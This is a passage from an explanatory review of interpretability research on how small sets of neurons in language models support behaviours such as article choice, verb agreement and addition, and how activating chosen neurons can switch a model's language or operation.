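At a KL of 4.99, the tokens the model originally predicted are nearly 150 times less likely, while at a KL of 0.053 they have lost about 5% of their probability. The bottom two rows differ only in the six neurons, so these neurons account for almost all of the recovery from 3.15 to 0.053.

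Removing six neurons does more damage than removing a set of 86,012 that includes them. One possible reason is that some of the other neurons in these layers make words that start with a consonant more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. Another is that the rest of the layers work poorly when given an unfamiliar state. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The six neurons aren't always necessary. With them removed, the model still completes some common expressions, such as "to give you an" with "example". The full community that contains the six passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts from the wider evaluation, and 99.7% of these prompts ended in "an". This is good evidence that the community is linked to the article, although neurons can affect the model's output on a prompt without passing all three tests on it.

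To see how the six neurons share the work, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the set passes. They silenced everything else in the six layers apart from the "always on" neurons and tried all 64 subsets of the six. These are some of the results, with each neuron named by its layer:

| Neurons kept | Mean KL | Expected tokens become less likely by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 1.06 |
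| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 | 1.06 to 1.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 | 9 |
| None | 4.56 | 96 |

Removing any one of the six neurons barely changes the behaviour, even though the layer-14 neuron has the largest effect on its own. Removing both the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons weakens the behaviour, and removing the layer-12 neuron as well makes it mostly fail. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

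The neurons' effects don't simply add up, however. The layer-14 neuron is stronger alone than the layer-5 neuron, but in the experiment the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons together did at least as well as the layer-14 and layer-12 neurons. The neurons may affect each other, since the layer-5 neuron's output to the residual stream becomes part of the input to the later ones.

The table also suggests that not all six neurons found by the search are needed. On these prompts, the neurons in layers 5 and 14, along with the "always on" ones, preserve the prediction almost as well as the full set.

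Other communities have much less redundancy. One group of seven neurons, in four layers between 23 and 27, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware that disguises itself as Delta.exe, the model gives "Delta" a probability near 1 as the next word after "should check the". Without the seven neurons, the most likely next word is "location", with a probability of 0.85. When Shilov and colleagues repeated the subset experiment on this group, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37, which makes the expected tokens about 1,600 times less likely.

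That result shows that the other six neurons can't replace the one in layer 23. Some of the thousands of other neurons in those layers might be able to, but the experiment had already silenced them. Removing the same neuron from an otherwise intact model might therefore do less damage.

### What "sufficient" leaves out

The sufficiency test for "an" leaves most of the model running, including all the attention heads and all 372,736 neurons in the other 26 layers. The interventions apply only at the last token of the prompt, so every neuron in the six chosen layers still works normally on the earlier tokens. The ten neurons left active in those layers can stand in for all 86,016 at that one position, but they can't produce a sentence.

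These neurons also do not determine the word "essential". Thousands of words begin with a vowel, and the rest of the model has to select those that suit a sentence about diagnostic services. Almost all of what the prediction needs from these six layers at this point passes through the six neurons and the four "always on" ones.

The restriction to the last token matters more for other behaviours. Shilov and colleagues give the example of "2+5=", where some neurons might process the numbers at earlier tokens while others add them at the last token. Their method would find only the second group, so the first would stay active during every test.

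Some researchers use a stricter test of sufficiency. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that still work when all other connections between components are set to zero. The model had to say that John gave a drink to Mary, not to John. With only three connections left, it got 86.7% of the answers right. But these connections run between large components, from the input to the first MLP layer, then to an attention head, and then to the output. The MLP layer alone has 3,072 neurons in the small version of GPT-2, so we can learn little from this result about how few neurons could do the task.

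### Redundancy and self-repair

The "an" neurons are redundant because several of them push towards the same result at the same time. Removing a component can also change what other parts of the model do. McGrath and colleagues found this in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. They named this the Hydra effect, and researchers now usually call it self-repair.

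Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads in several families of models. They compare the total change in the right token's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head itself adds to that score:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair makes up the other 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

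Normalisation causes part of this compensation. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5. But if the stream is now 2% shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, which raises the score by about 2% to 14.79. The score has fallen by only 0.21, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

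They trace another part of this repair to individual MLP neurons. If an early component adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In one experiment on Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But the responsible neurons differ between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no single neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

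There are also true backups, which do little until something else fails. The eight backup heads that complete "John gave a drink to" in GPT-2-small are the best-documented example. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component by every measurement made on that component in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Their solution is to measure each component twice:

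growth = effect of ablating it after the main set is gone − effect of ablating it while the main set is present

A backup has a large growth score, while an irrelevant component scores about zero. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2-small this way, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backups ranked slightly below average, so the backups compensate for particular heads rather than for damage in general. The method requires researchers to know the main set in advance.

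Nearly all of this evidence comes from removing attention heads or whole layers. Nobody has shown that the same amount of repair follows the loss of a single MLP neuron. But normalisation and later neurons respond to changes in the residual stream, whatever component caused them, so some repair is likely.

A null result from ablating single neurons is therefore weak evidence against control by a set. Someone who tested the "an" neurons one at a time, under the conditions of the subset experiment, would have found six that each seemed to do nothing. Chen and colleagues report an even clearer case. Removing any one of their three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names.

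Researchers can't attribute every null result to redundancy, because then nobody could ever refute a claim of control. If they suspect that backup neurons have hidden an effect, they should find those neurons and show that the behaviour fails when they remove them together with the original set. The backups also count towards the size of the set, so if a behaviour fails only after 500 neurons are removed, a small set doesn't control it.

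### More than one sufficient set

If some neurons can replace others, several different sets may each be enough for the same behaviour. The best evidence again concerns attention heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of each head in a model by a separate number between 0 and 1, and adjusted these numbers so that the model predicted the right text as well as possible. The adjustment slightly favoured numbers closer to 0, so a head whose number stayed near 1 was probably helping. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points.

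The heads selected differed greatly across the ten runs. For questions about syntax in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.4% of heads counted as helpful in every run, while 68.5% did in at least one. For mathematics, the figures were 25.3% and 75.0%. Nam and colleagues conclude that models contain several sufficient sets with little overlap, and that a head can help or hinder depending on which others are active.

The selections of heads overlapped more than expected by chance. Across the four models in the study, about a quarter of heads counted as helpful for syntax. Ten unrelated selections of that size would together cover about 95% of heads, and ten identical ones would cover 25%. The actual selections covered between 68% and 73%. Some of the variation may also come from noise in the fitting procedure.

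Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits by penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. For the task with John and Mary, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each got every answer right in isolation. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

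The second circuit doesn't work as a spare. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit was still there. Either the second circuit depends on the few connections it shares with the first, or the other remaining connections interfere with it. The first circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary by the usual tests, even though it isn't the only circuit that can do the task.

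How much this shows about the model's normal operation is open to dispute. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, but their own theory suggests a less interesting possibility. A network has so many possible subsets of connections that some are bound to add up to nearly the same output, and a search for subsets that give the right answer will find them. A circuit that works in isolation for this reason need not correspond to a separate mechanism. The circuits also partly overlapped. The search found no accurate circuit for the whole task without the three connections described above, and succeeded only when Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names.

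Li and Subramani found a similar mix of variation and overlap among individual neurons. For each example of a task, they selected the 10% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. Neurons selected for at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's selection. Yet on four of the six tasks, ablating these shared neurons did clearly more damage than ablating the same number of random neurons. In models of the size they studied, 4% of the selection is around a thousand neurons, which is a small fraction of the model but far more than a handful. The selection also depended heavily on the attribution method. Two methods produced sets for the same task that shared, on average, only 16% of their combined neurons.

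Yavuz tested different subsets of much smaller groups of neurons, using questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model answered "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never changed an answer in this way. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that made the model favour Simba had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

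Across the three models, the full group of 12 neurons reversed the model's preference on 28 questions. On 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could do so alone. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model's original margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the models were small, so the exact numbers may not replicate. The pattern still makes sense, because a small change is enough to reverse the preference when the margin is small, and many different sets of neurons can produce one.

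## Removal results on two narrow tasks: verb agreement and addition

The six "an" neurons support a choice that depends only on the previous word. Verb agreement and addition are more demanding because the model must combine information from different places in the prompt. Researchers have found relatively small sets of neurons for both tasks, ranging from 28 in one layer to 3,200 across half of a model's layers.

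### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of unfinished sentence. Each sentence is paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural, which changes the correct verb.

| Position of the subject | Example | Right verb | Partner's verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the verb | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
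| Before a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Before a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The third type is a good test because the subject is singular but the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get it wrong.

Averaged over the four types, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Completeness was also nearly perfect, because when Arora and colleagues held only those neurons at their averages, the model lost almost all of its preference for the right verb. The set is therefore close to both sufficient and necessary, although attention kept working and had to carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence.

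The test compares the model's scores for two forms of the same verb, so it doesn't measure whether the model would produce a verb at all. A neuron that made a verb likely after all of these sentences would raise both scores equally and wouldn't change the difference between them.

The figure of 200 also counts a neuron once for each token at which it matters. A neuron that is important at both "secretaries" and "cars" counts twice, so the number of different neurons is somewhat lower. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list 100 top-scoring combinations of neuron and token, involving about 90 different neurons. Eighty-two of the combinations are at the last token, where the model predicts the verb.

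The neurons' positions fit the expected order of steps, in which the model identifies whether the subject is singular or plural and then chooses the verb form. The neurons that matter at "secretaries" are mostly in the middle layers, and several respond to a noun's number. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. The neurons that matter at "cars" are mostly in the last few layers and relate to the form of the upcoming verb.

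But many of these neurons are not dedicated to English agreement. The highest-scoring one, in layer 30, activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A neuron in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". These neurons distinguish the paired sentences well, but they would be poor detectors of agreement in ordinary text.

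Whether 200 neurons count as a small set depends on the purpose. They are about 0.04% of the model's neurons, far fewer than we'd expect if agreement were spread across most of them. But 200 neurons are hard to follow at once, which Arora and colleagues name as a limitation. The connections between neurons are even harder to follow. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

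Any cutoff for the size of the set is also somewhat arbitrary, because the attribution scores in the list of 100 fall from 0.52 to 0.03 without a sharp drop between important and unimportant neurons. Requiring near-perfect faithfulness makes the set larger too. If the right verb normally leads by 4, the model still chooses it when the lead falls to 1, so far fewer neurons might be enough to get the answer right. Yao and colleagues found 18 agreement neurons, but they used a different model and a different standard, so the two counts don't conflict. The agreement result supports the idea of a concentrated set of neurons, but not one as small as a handful.

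### Why the choice of unit matters so much

Arora and colleagues worked with the 14,336 activations in each MLP layer. If they had used the layer's output, which mixes those activations into 4,096 numbers, the set would have been about 100 times larger.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 after a plural noun and 0 after a singular one. Ablating that activation removes the whole signal. In the layer's output, the same signal is a small change to thousands of numbers, because the neuron's write direction generally has thousands of nonzero entries. Ablating ten of those numbers removes very little of the signal and also removes part of what every other neuron in the layer wrote. The same computation can therefore be described with fewer neuron activations than output numbers.

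The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for activations varied more widely and included more extreme values, so a short list of the highest ones captured more of the total effect. The highest scores for outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while those for activations were spread more evenly through the model. Arora and colleagues found a similar hundredfold difference in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. Earlier circuit studies mostly used MLP outputs to compare neurons with other units, which made neurons look worse than they are.

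The main alternative to analysing neurons is to use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. If a model spreads each concept over many neurons, a good autoencoder should recover the concept as one feature, so circuits built from features should be much smaller than those built from neurons.

For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues compared neuron circuits with circuits built from the features of published autoencoders, which had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The neuron circuits were somewhat larger when both used integrated gradients, but about the same size when both used RelP. Neurons also have the practical advantage of needing no reconstruction. An autoencoder never reproduces the original vector exactly, so a circuit built from its features may need an extra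 "error" component that nobody can interpret.

This is evidence against the strongest forms of superposition, at least for grammatical number. It is not decisive, because the autoencoders may have failed to find the model's real features, in which case neurons would match the autoencoders' features without being especially good units.

### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

The addition result involves a smaller set of neurons and a more limited test. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% of the layer. They selected the neurons whose alignment with the sum's subspace exceeded 0.4, a cut-off they chose by eye.

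The researchers then asked the model every sum from 1+1 to 100+100. The intact model got 95% right. Accuracy fell to 24% when they set the 28 neurons to zero, but only to 86% when they set the other 14,308 neurons in the layer to zero. The same 28 neurons also matter for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each intervention. The calendar and clock questions use offsets of up to one full cycle.

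| Question | Intact model | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |

The neurons are important for all four tasks but not strictly necessary for any of them. Without them, the model still gets about a quarter of sums and half of clock questions right, which is far better than chance. Other neurons must therefore contribute too.

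Reversing the signs of the activations does more harm than setting them to zero. We'd expect this if the activations carry information about the particular answer, because reversing them would then push the model towards a wrong answer rather than just remove the information. But reversing also moves each activation twice as far from its normal value as zeroing does, so some of the extra damage may come from the size of the change.

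The 86% figure is good evidence that these neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition. It is much weaker evidence about the whole model, since the other 31 layers and all the attention heads were intact. Most of the new errors with only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons that help with large numbers.

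### How the neurons represent a sum

The cycles that the groups of neurons track have lengths of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A cycle works like a clock with one hand. For a sum n and a cycle of length T, the position of the hand is given by two numbers:

cos(2πn / T) and sin(2πn / T)

For 18 + 4 = 22, the hand on the clock of length 10 points to 2, which gives the last digit. On the clock of length 2 the hand points to 0, so the sum is even. On the clock of length 100 it points to 22.

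The longest clock could identify any sum below 100 by itself, but 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could make the model confuse them. They are 36 degrees apart on the clock of length 10 and 180 degrees apart on the clock of length 2. This explains why ablating the two neurons for odd and even sums blurs the answer towards its neighbours. The other clocks still give roughly the right position, but the model has lost its best way to tell adjacent numbers apart.

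Those two neurons write in almost exactly the same direction within the sum's subspace, with a cosine of 0.997, but they have opposite effects because one always has a negative activation. Looking only at their write directions would wrongly suggest that they do the same thing.

In the longer cycles, several neurons represent the answer together, not individually. Each neuron has a fixed write direction, which acts as an arrow on the clock face, and its activation stretches, shrinks or reverses that arrow. The arrows add up to one that points to the right sum.

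A gated neuron is well suited to this because it multiplies two quantities, and combining two positions on a clock requires multiplication:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

On the clock questions, the gate vector responds mainly to one of the numbers and the up vector mainly to the other in 17 of the 28 neurons. In one neuron of the length-5 group, the gate product is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up product is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The activation is large only when both are true, in which case the sum is also one more than a multiple of five. On plain addition, both vectors respond to a mix of the two numbers in all 28 neurons.

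### Months, weekdays and unfamiliar wording

The model uses its ordinary addition neurons for months and weekdays, rather than 12-month or 7-day cycles. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying the answer-carrying part of the residual stream from a question about months into an unrelated sum. The model then gave the total for the months question, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high. The copying never raised the probability of a month's name. It also produced correct totals from many months questions that the model had answered wrongly. For example, the model could reach 30 for "twenty months after October" but then fail to convert it to June.

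The neurons also matter when the wording changes, which makes it less likely that they respond only to one template. Feucht and colleagues tried two new wordings each for months, weekdays and hours, and setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on all six. For one weekday question, accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. It was 98% when only those 28 neurons were kept active in layer 18.

The sufficiency result was less consistent. On questions about what time a flight leaves, the intact model got only 39% right. Accuracy fell to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons active in the layer, so for this wording they could not reproduce even their own layer's contribution.

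### A bag of heuristics

In an earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that arithmetic involved many more neurons. They studied Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model above, and three other models, replacing each neuron's activation with its value from a different calculation and measuring the effect on the answer. For each of the four basic operations, they needed about 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, or about 3,200 in total, to reproduce most of the model's performance.

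They describe these neurons as a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it. In "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond to patterns in the two numbers. No heuristic identifies 158 by itself, but together they give it the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one pattern. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because the list included many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with one of them. Removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic cut accuracy on the calculations it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other calculations. The model often still answered correctly because several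 other heuristics supported the same answer.

Removing neurons from several relevant heuristics at once reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons in each middle and late layer, chosen separately for each calculation, brought accuracy close to zero. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy far less.

The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that tracks a cycle of length 2 also acts as a heuristic for telling odd numbers from even ones, and one that tracks a cycle of length 10 acts as a heuristic for the last digit. A neuron with a cycle of length 100 could look like a detector for a range of answers if researchers tested it only on small sums. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such cycles but consider them only part of the mechanism.

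The gap between 28 and 3,200 arises mostly because the studies left different amounts of the model intact. Feucht and colleagues removed neurons from one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues removed them from 16 layers at once and also ablated most attention heads. Results from Arora and colleagues confirm that the model continues to compute the sum after layer 18. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, they found neurons linked to each possible last digit of a sum, all in layer 19 or later. One of these neurons separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track remainders after division by numbers from 2 to 9 and found clear cases only for 2 and 5, which fits the cycles in layer 18.

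In Llama-3.1-8B, 28 neurons therefore carry out most of one layer's part in addition, but they do not perform addition on their own.

### Whether the addition neurons decide to add

The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall with the sum, whereas a neuron that controlled whether the model adds should behave similarly on all addition problems. Copying the signal that the 28 neurons help produce changes which number or month the model gives, but not whether it gives a number or a month. Both results suggest that these neurons carry out addition after something else has selected it.

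The information needed for that selection also arrives early. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 that copies the plus, minus, times or division sign to the last token, where the model computes the answer. That head only copies the sign, so the selection could happen at any later point. The layer 19 neuron that Liu used to turn addition into multiplication is a better candidate for making the selection than any of the 28.

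Comparing operations could help settle this, but the existing comparison is hard to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. This figure seems to be based on the proportion of neurons in either of two operations' sets that are in both, which averages 54%. For two sets of 3,200, that means about 2,240 shared neurons, or 70% of each set, so most of the important neurons take part in more than one operation. The rest might help to select an operation, but they could instead respond to patterns that are useful for only one.

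Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that require addition. Ablating the 28 neurons while the model subtracts would directly test whether they determine which operation the model performs. If subtraction suffered as much as addition, they could hardly have that role. The kinds of wrong answers the model gives without these neurons would also be informative. Wrong totals would point to damaged computation, while differences, products or ordinary words would suggest that the model was no longer doing addition.

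The answer is probably similar for the agreement neurons, which represent whether the subject is singular or plural and favour the matching verb. The test compares only two verb forms, so it can't identify a neuron that turns agreement on or off.

### Models trained to have few connections

Unlike Llama, the models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* were trained to have small circuits. Researchers at OpenAI trained these small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

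They tested 20 simple choices between two possible next tokens. For each, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right token. At every token, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over ordinary code. This test is more demanding than those for agreement and addition because nothing outside the circuit runs normally, including attention and the other layers.

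One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron is active on either kind of opening mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The full circuit has 9 connections among 12 nodes, which include neurons, individual attention-head channels, and the places where components read from or write to the residual stream.

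These circuits fit the phrase "a few neurons" much better than the agreement or addition sets do. Removing them severely damaged performance on their tasks, so they are necessary as well as sufficient. But some of their nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training text, and the quotation neurons compute which mark to use, not whether the string should end.

Other circuits were less tidy. The diagram of the circuit for closing nested lists shows only 7 nodes and 4 connections, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. The simplified account still helped predict when the model would fail. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, including in ordinary models of similar ability.

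Ordinary models may therefore use a similar method, but their circuits are larger. At the same overall loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. These results show that a transformer can perform some narrow behaviours with very few neurons, but not that ordinary training produces such small circuits. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which makes them impractical for large systems.

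*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the comparison from neurons to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had understandable roles of their own, unlike the weights in ordinary models. But even a weight with a clear role in one circuit can be part of many others and contribute differently to each.

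## Evidence from activation: switching a behaviour by setting a few neurons

Ablation can show that a model needs certain neurons for a behaviour, but not that those neurons can start it. To test that, researchers set the neurons' activations directly. In one model, changing the activation of a single neuron switches answers from English to Chinese. Such results are easy to misread, because a large change in activation can give a neuron effects that it never has in ordinary use.

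### Clamping, scaling and adding

Clamping a neuron fixes its activation at a chosen value. Scaling multiplies the neuron's existing activation. Adding puts a multiple of the neuron's write direction into the residual stream, on top of the neuron's normal output.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on one token and 0.1 on another. Clamping it at 4 gives 4 on both tokens, scaling it by 2 gives 4 and 0.2, and adding 2 gives 4 and 2.1. Clamping can switch on a neuron whose activation is zero, which scaling can't do, but it erases any information the neuron normally carries about the token.

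In most models, clamping a neuron at c when its activation is a has the same effect as adding c − a. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models are exceptions because they normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. This normalisation limits how much the layer can add to the stream, however active one neuron becomes.

### How big a push is needed

Liu calls the size of an intervention its dose, by analogy with drugs: too little does nothing and too much is toxic. The intervention adds t times the neuron's write direction v to the residual stream r:

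r(t) = r + t·v

Whether a given t is large depends on the lengths of r and v, written ‖r‖ and ‖v‖. Liu therefore measures the dose against a budget B:

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

g = t / B

At g = 1, the added vector is as long as the original stream.

Later layers normalise the stream before they read it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. They therefore respond to how far the dose has turned the stream towards v. The cosine of the angle θ between the two measures this. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. Most write directions start almost at right angles to the stream, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

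cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The cosines that Liu measured in six models matched this formula to two decimal places.

For example, let r = (10, 0) and v = (0, 0.5), so B is 10 / 0.5 = 20. A dose of 10 changes the stream to (10, 5), which has a length of about 11.18. The cosine between the changed stream and v is 5 / 11.18, or about 0.45, and the formula gives the same answer with g = 0.5.

Now suppose that this neuron behaves like the one that makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add, which takes effect at a cosine of about 0.3 and ruins the text at about 0.84. Given "7+5=", the model would respond as follows:

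| Dose t | g | Residual stream | cos θ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (10, 0) | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.2 | (10, 2) | 0.20 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.5 | (10, 5) | 0.45 | 35 |
| 20 | 1 | (10, 10) | 0.71 | 35 |
| 40 | 2 | (10, 20) | 0.89 | Incoherent text |

The model switches to multiplication at a dose of about 6.3, and its text collapses at about 31. Liu calls the range between these doses the control window. The upper edge is somewhat gradual, since the real neuron's output began to degrade at a cosine of about 0.75, equivalent to a dose of 23 here.

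The example also suggests why a very large dose is destructive. After the stream is rescaled to its original length, the information it started with keeps 89% of its strength at a dose of 10 but only 45% at a dose of 40. At the higher dose, later layers receive mostly v, whatever the prompt.

Different neurons have different budgets. If B were 5 instead of 20, a dose of 10 would give g = 2 and incoherent text. Giving every neuron the same dose can therefore make a neuron appear only to damage the model, even though a smaller dose would have controlled the model's behaviour. Budgets tend to be larger in later layers, which leaves more room for control there.

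Liu usually detects collapse by counting how many adjacent word pairs in a text are distinct or, for Chinese text, by measuring how varied the characters are. This catches repetition but could miss fluent nonsense. The multiplication test is more reliable because only exact products count.

### From English to Chinese, and from adding to multiplying

The language neuron is in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Liu changed the neuron's activation, the model answered in Chinese on all 12 prompts that it would normally have answered in English. It did so even when instructed to reply only in English.

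At cosines from 0.30 to 0.70, the behaviour usually switched at the first token. Weaker pushes took longer. At a cosine of 0.20, half of the prompts had switched only after the model wrote about 96 tokens, and below about 0.18 the behaviour did not switch. A researcher who read only the first few words would therefore overestimate the lower edge of the window.

The answers mostly stayed in Chinese after Liu stopped pushing the neuron, but the Chinese text already written is enough to explain this. When Liu gave the model a Chinese opening without pushing the neuron, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 from its ordinary opening. The persistence therefore doesn't show that the neuron locked the model into a new state.

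The multiplication neuron works differently. Liu gave Llama-3.1-8B problems of the form "a+b=" and stimulated the neuron at thirteen strengths. Within the effective range, the model gave the product instead of the sum, even when the prompt included worked examples of addition. After the stimulation stopped, the model kept multiplying in only 8% to 33% of cases.

The product never appeared within the first six tokens, and stronger pushes didn't bring it forward from the eighth. This is odd, because the answer to a short sum normally takes only a token or two. If the neuron simply selected the operation for the calculation already under way, we'd expect the next token to change. The push may first change how the model sets out its answer, and that text may then help cause the multiplication. The text can't be the only cause, though, because the behaviour stops when the push ends.

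Liu also pushed random neurons for comparison with these two. The model still wrote fluent English or added correctly, so broken text doesn't explain why the random neurons failed to switch either behaviour.

A third neuron, in Qwen3.5-2B, makes the model declare every simple sum "mathematically impossible", though it needs a stronger push, with a cosine of about 0.6. Liu searched for a single neuron that controls output format but found none. To count, a neuron had to make the model produce valid JSON, not just an opening brace. Even a behaviour that seems simple to turn on or off may have no single neuron that controls it.

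### Forecasts for fifteen neurons

Liu acknowledges that the control window exists almost by definition. If a neuron can switch a behaviour while the text stays coherent, the switch must happen at a smaller dose than the one that makes the text collapse. The theory is informative only if it can predict which neurons have a window before anyone changes their activations.

The theory predicts the upper edge better than the lower one. In tests on 24 random neurons per model, text from the Llama and Qwen models collapsed at an average g of 1.37 to 1.65, depending on the model. Liu can therefore use a model's weights and one run on ordinary text to estimate the dose at which a new neuron will ruin the text. The theory gives no comparable formula for the dose that switches a behaviour, so Liu estimates that dose from similar behaviours.

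Liu and others report that refusals can also depend on only a few neurons. Liu then took 15 neurons from that line of work, across five models, and forecast whether each would have a control window before dosing it. Ten did. The forecasts were right for 11 of the 15, while always guessing "window" would have been right for 10.

One extra success is very weak evidence, because a forecaster with a two-thirds chance of being right each time would get at least 11 of 15 right about 40% of the time. Two of the four misses were neurons in the final layers. They had no effect at any dose that kept the text coherent, possibly because too few layers remained for the intervention to change behaviour. Liu had decided in advance not to count such cases against the theory, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain collapse but makes the claim about control harder to refute.

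Liu puts more weight on the predicted point of collapse, which was off by an average of 0.14 on the cosine scale, or about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. Small errors are easy to achieve on this scale because most of the models hardly differ on it. A g of 1.37 corresponds to a cosine of 0.81, and a g of 1.65 to 0.86. Predicting about 0.83 for every neuron in a Llama or Qwen model would therefore come close to the theory's forecast before any adjustment for depth.

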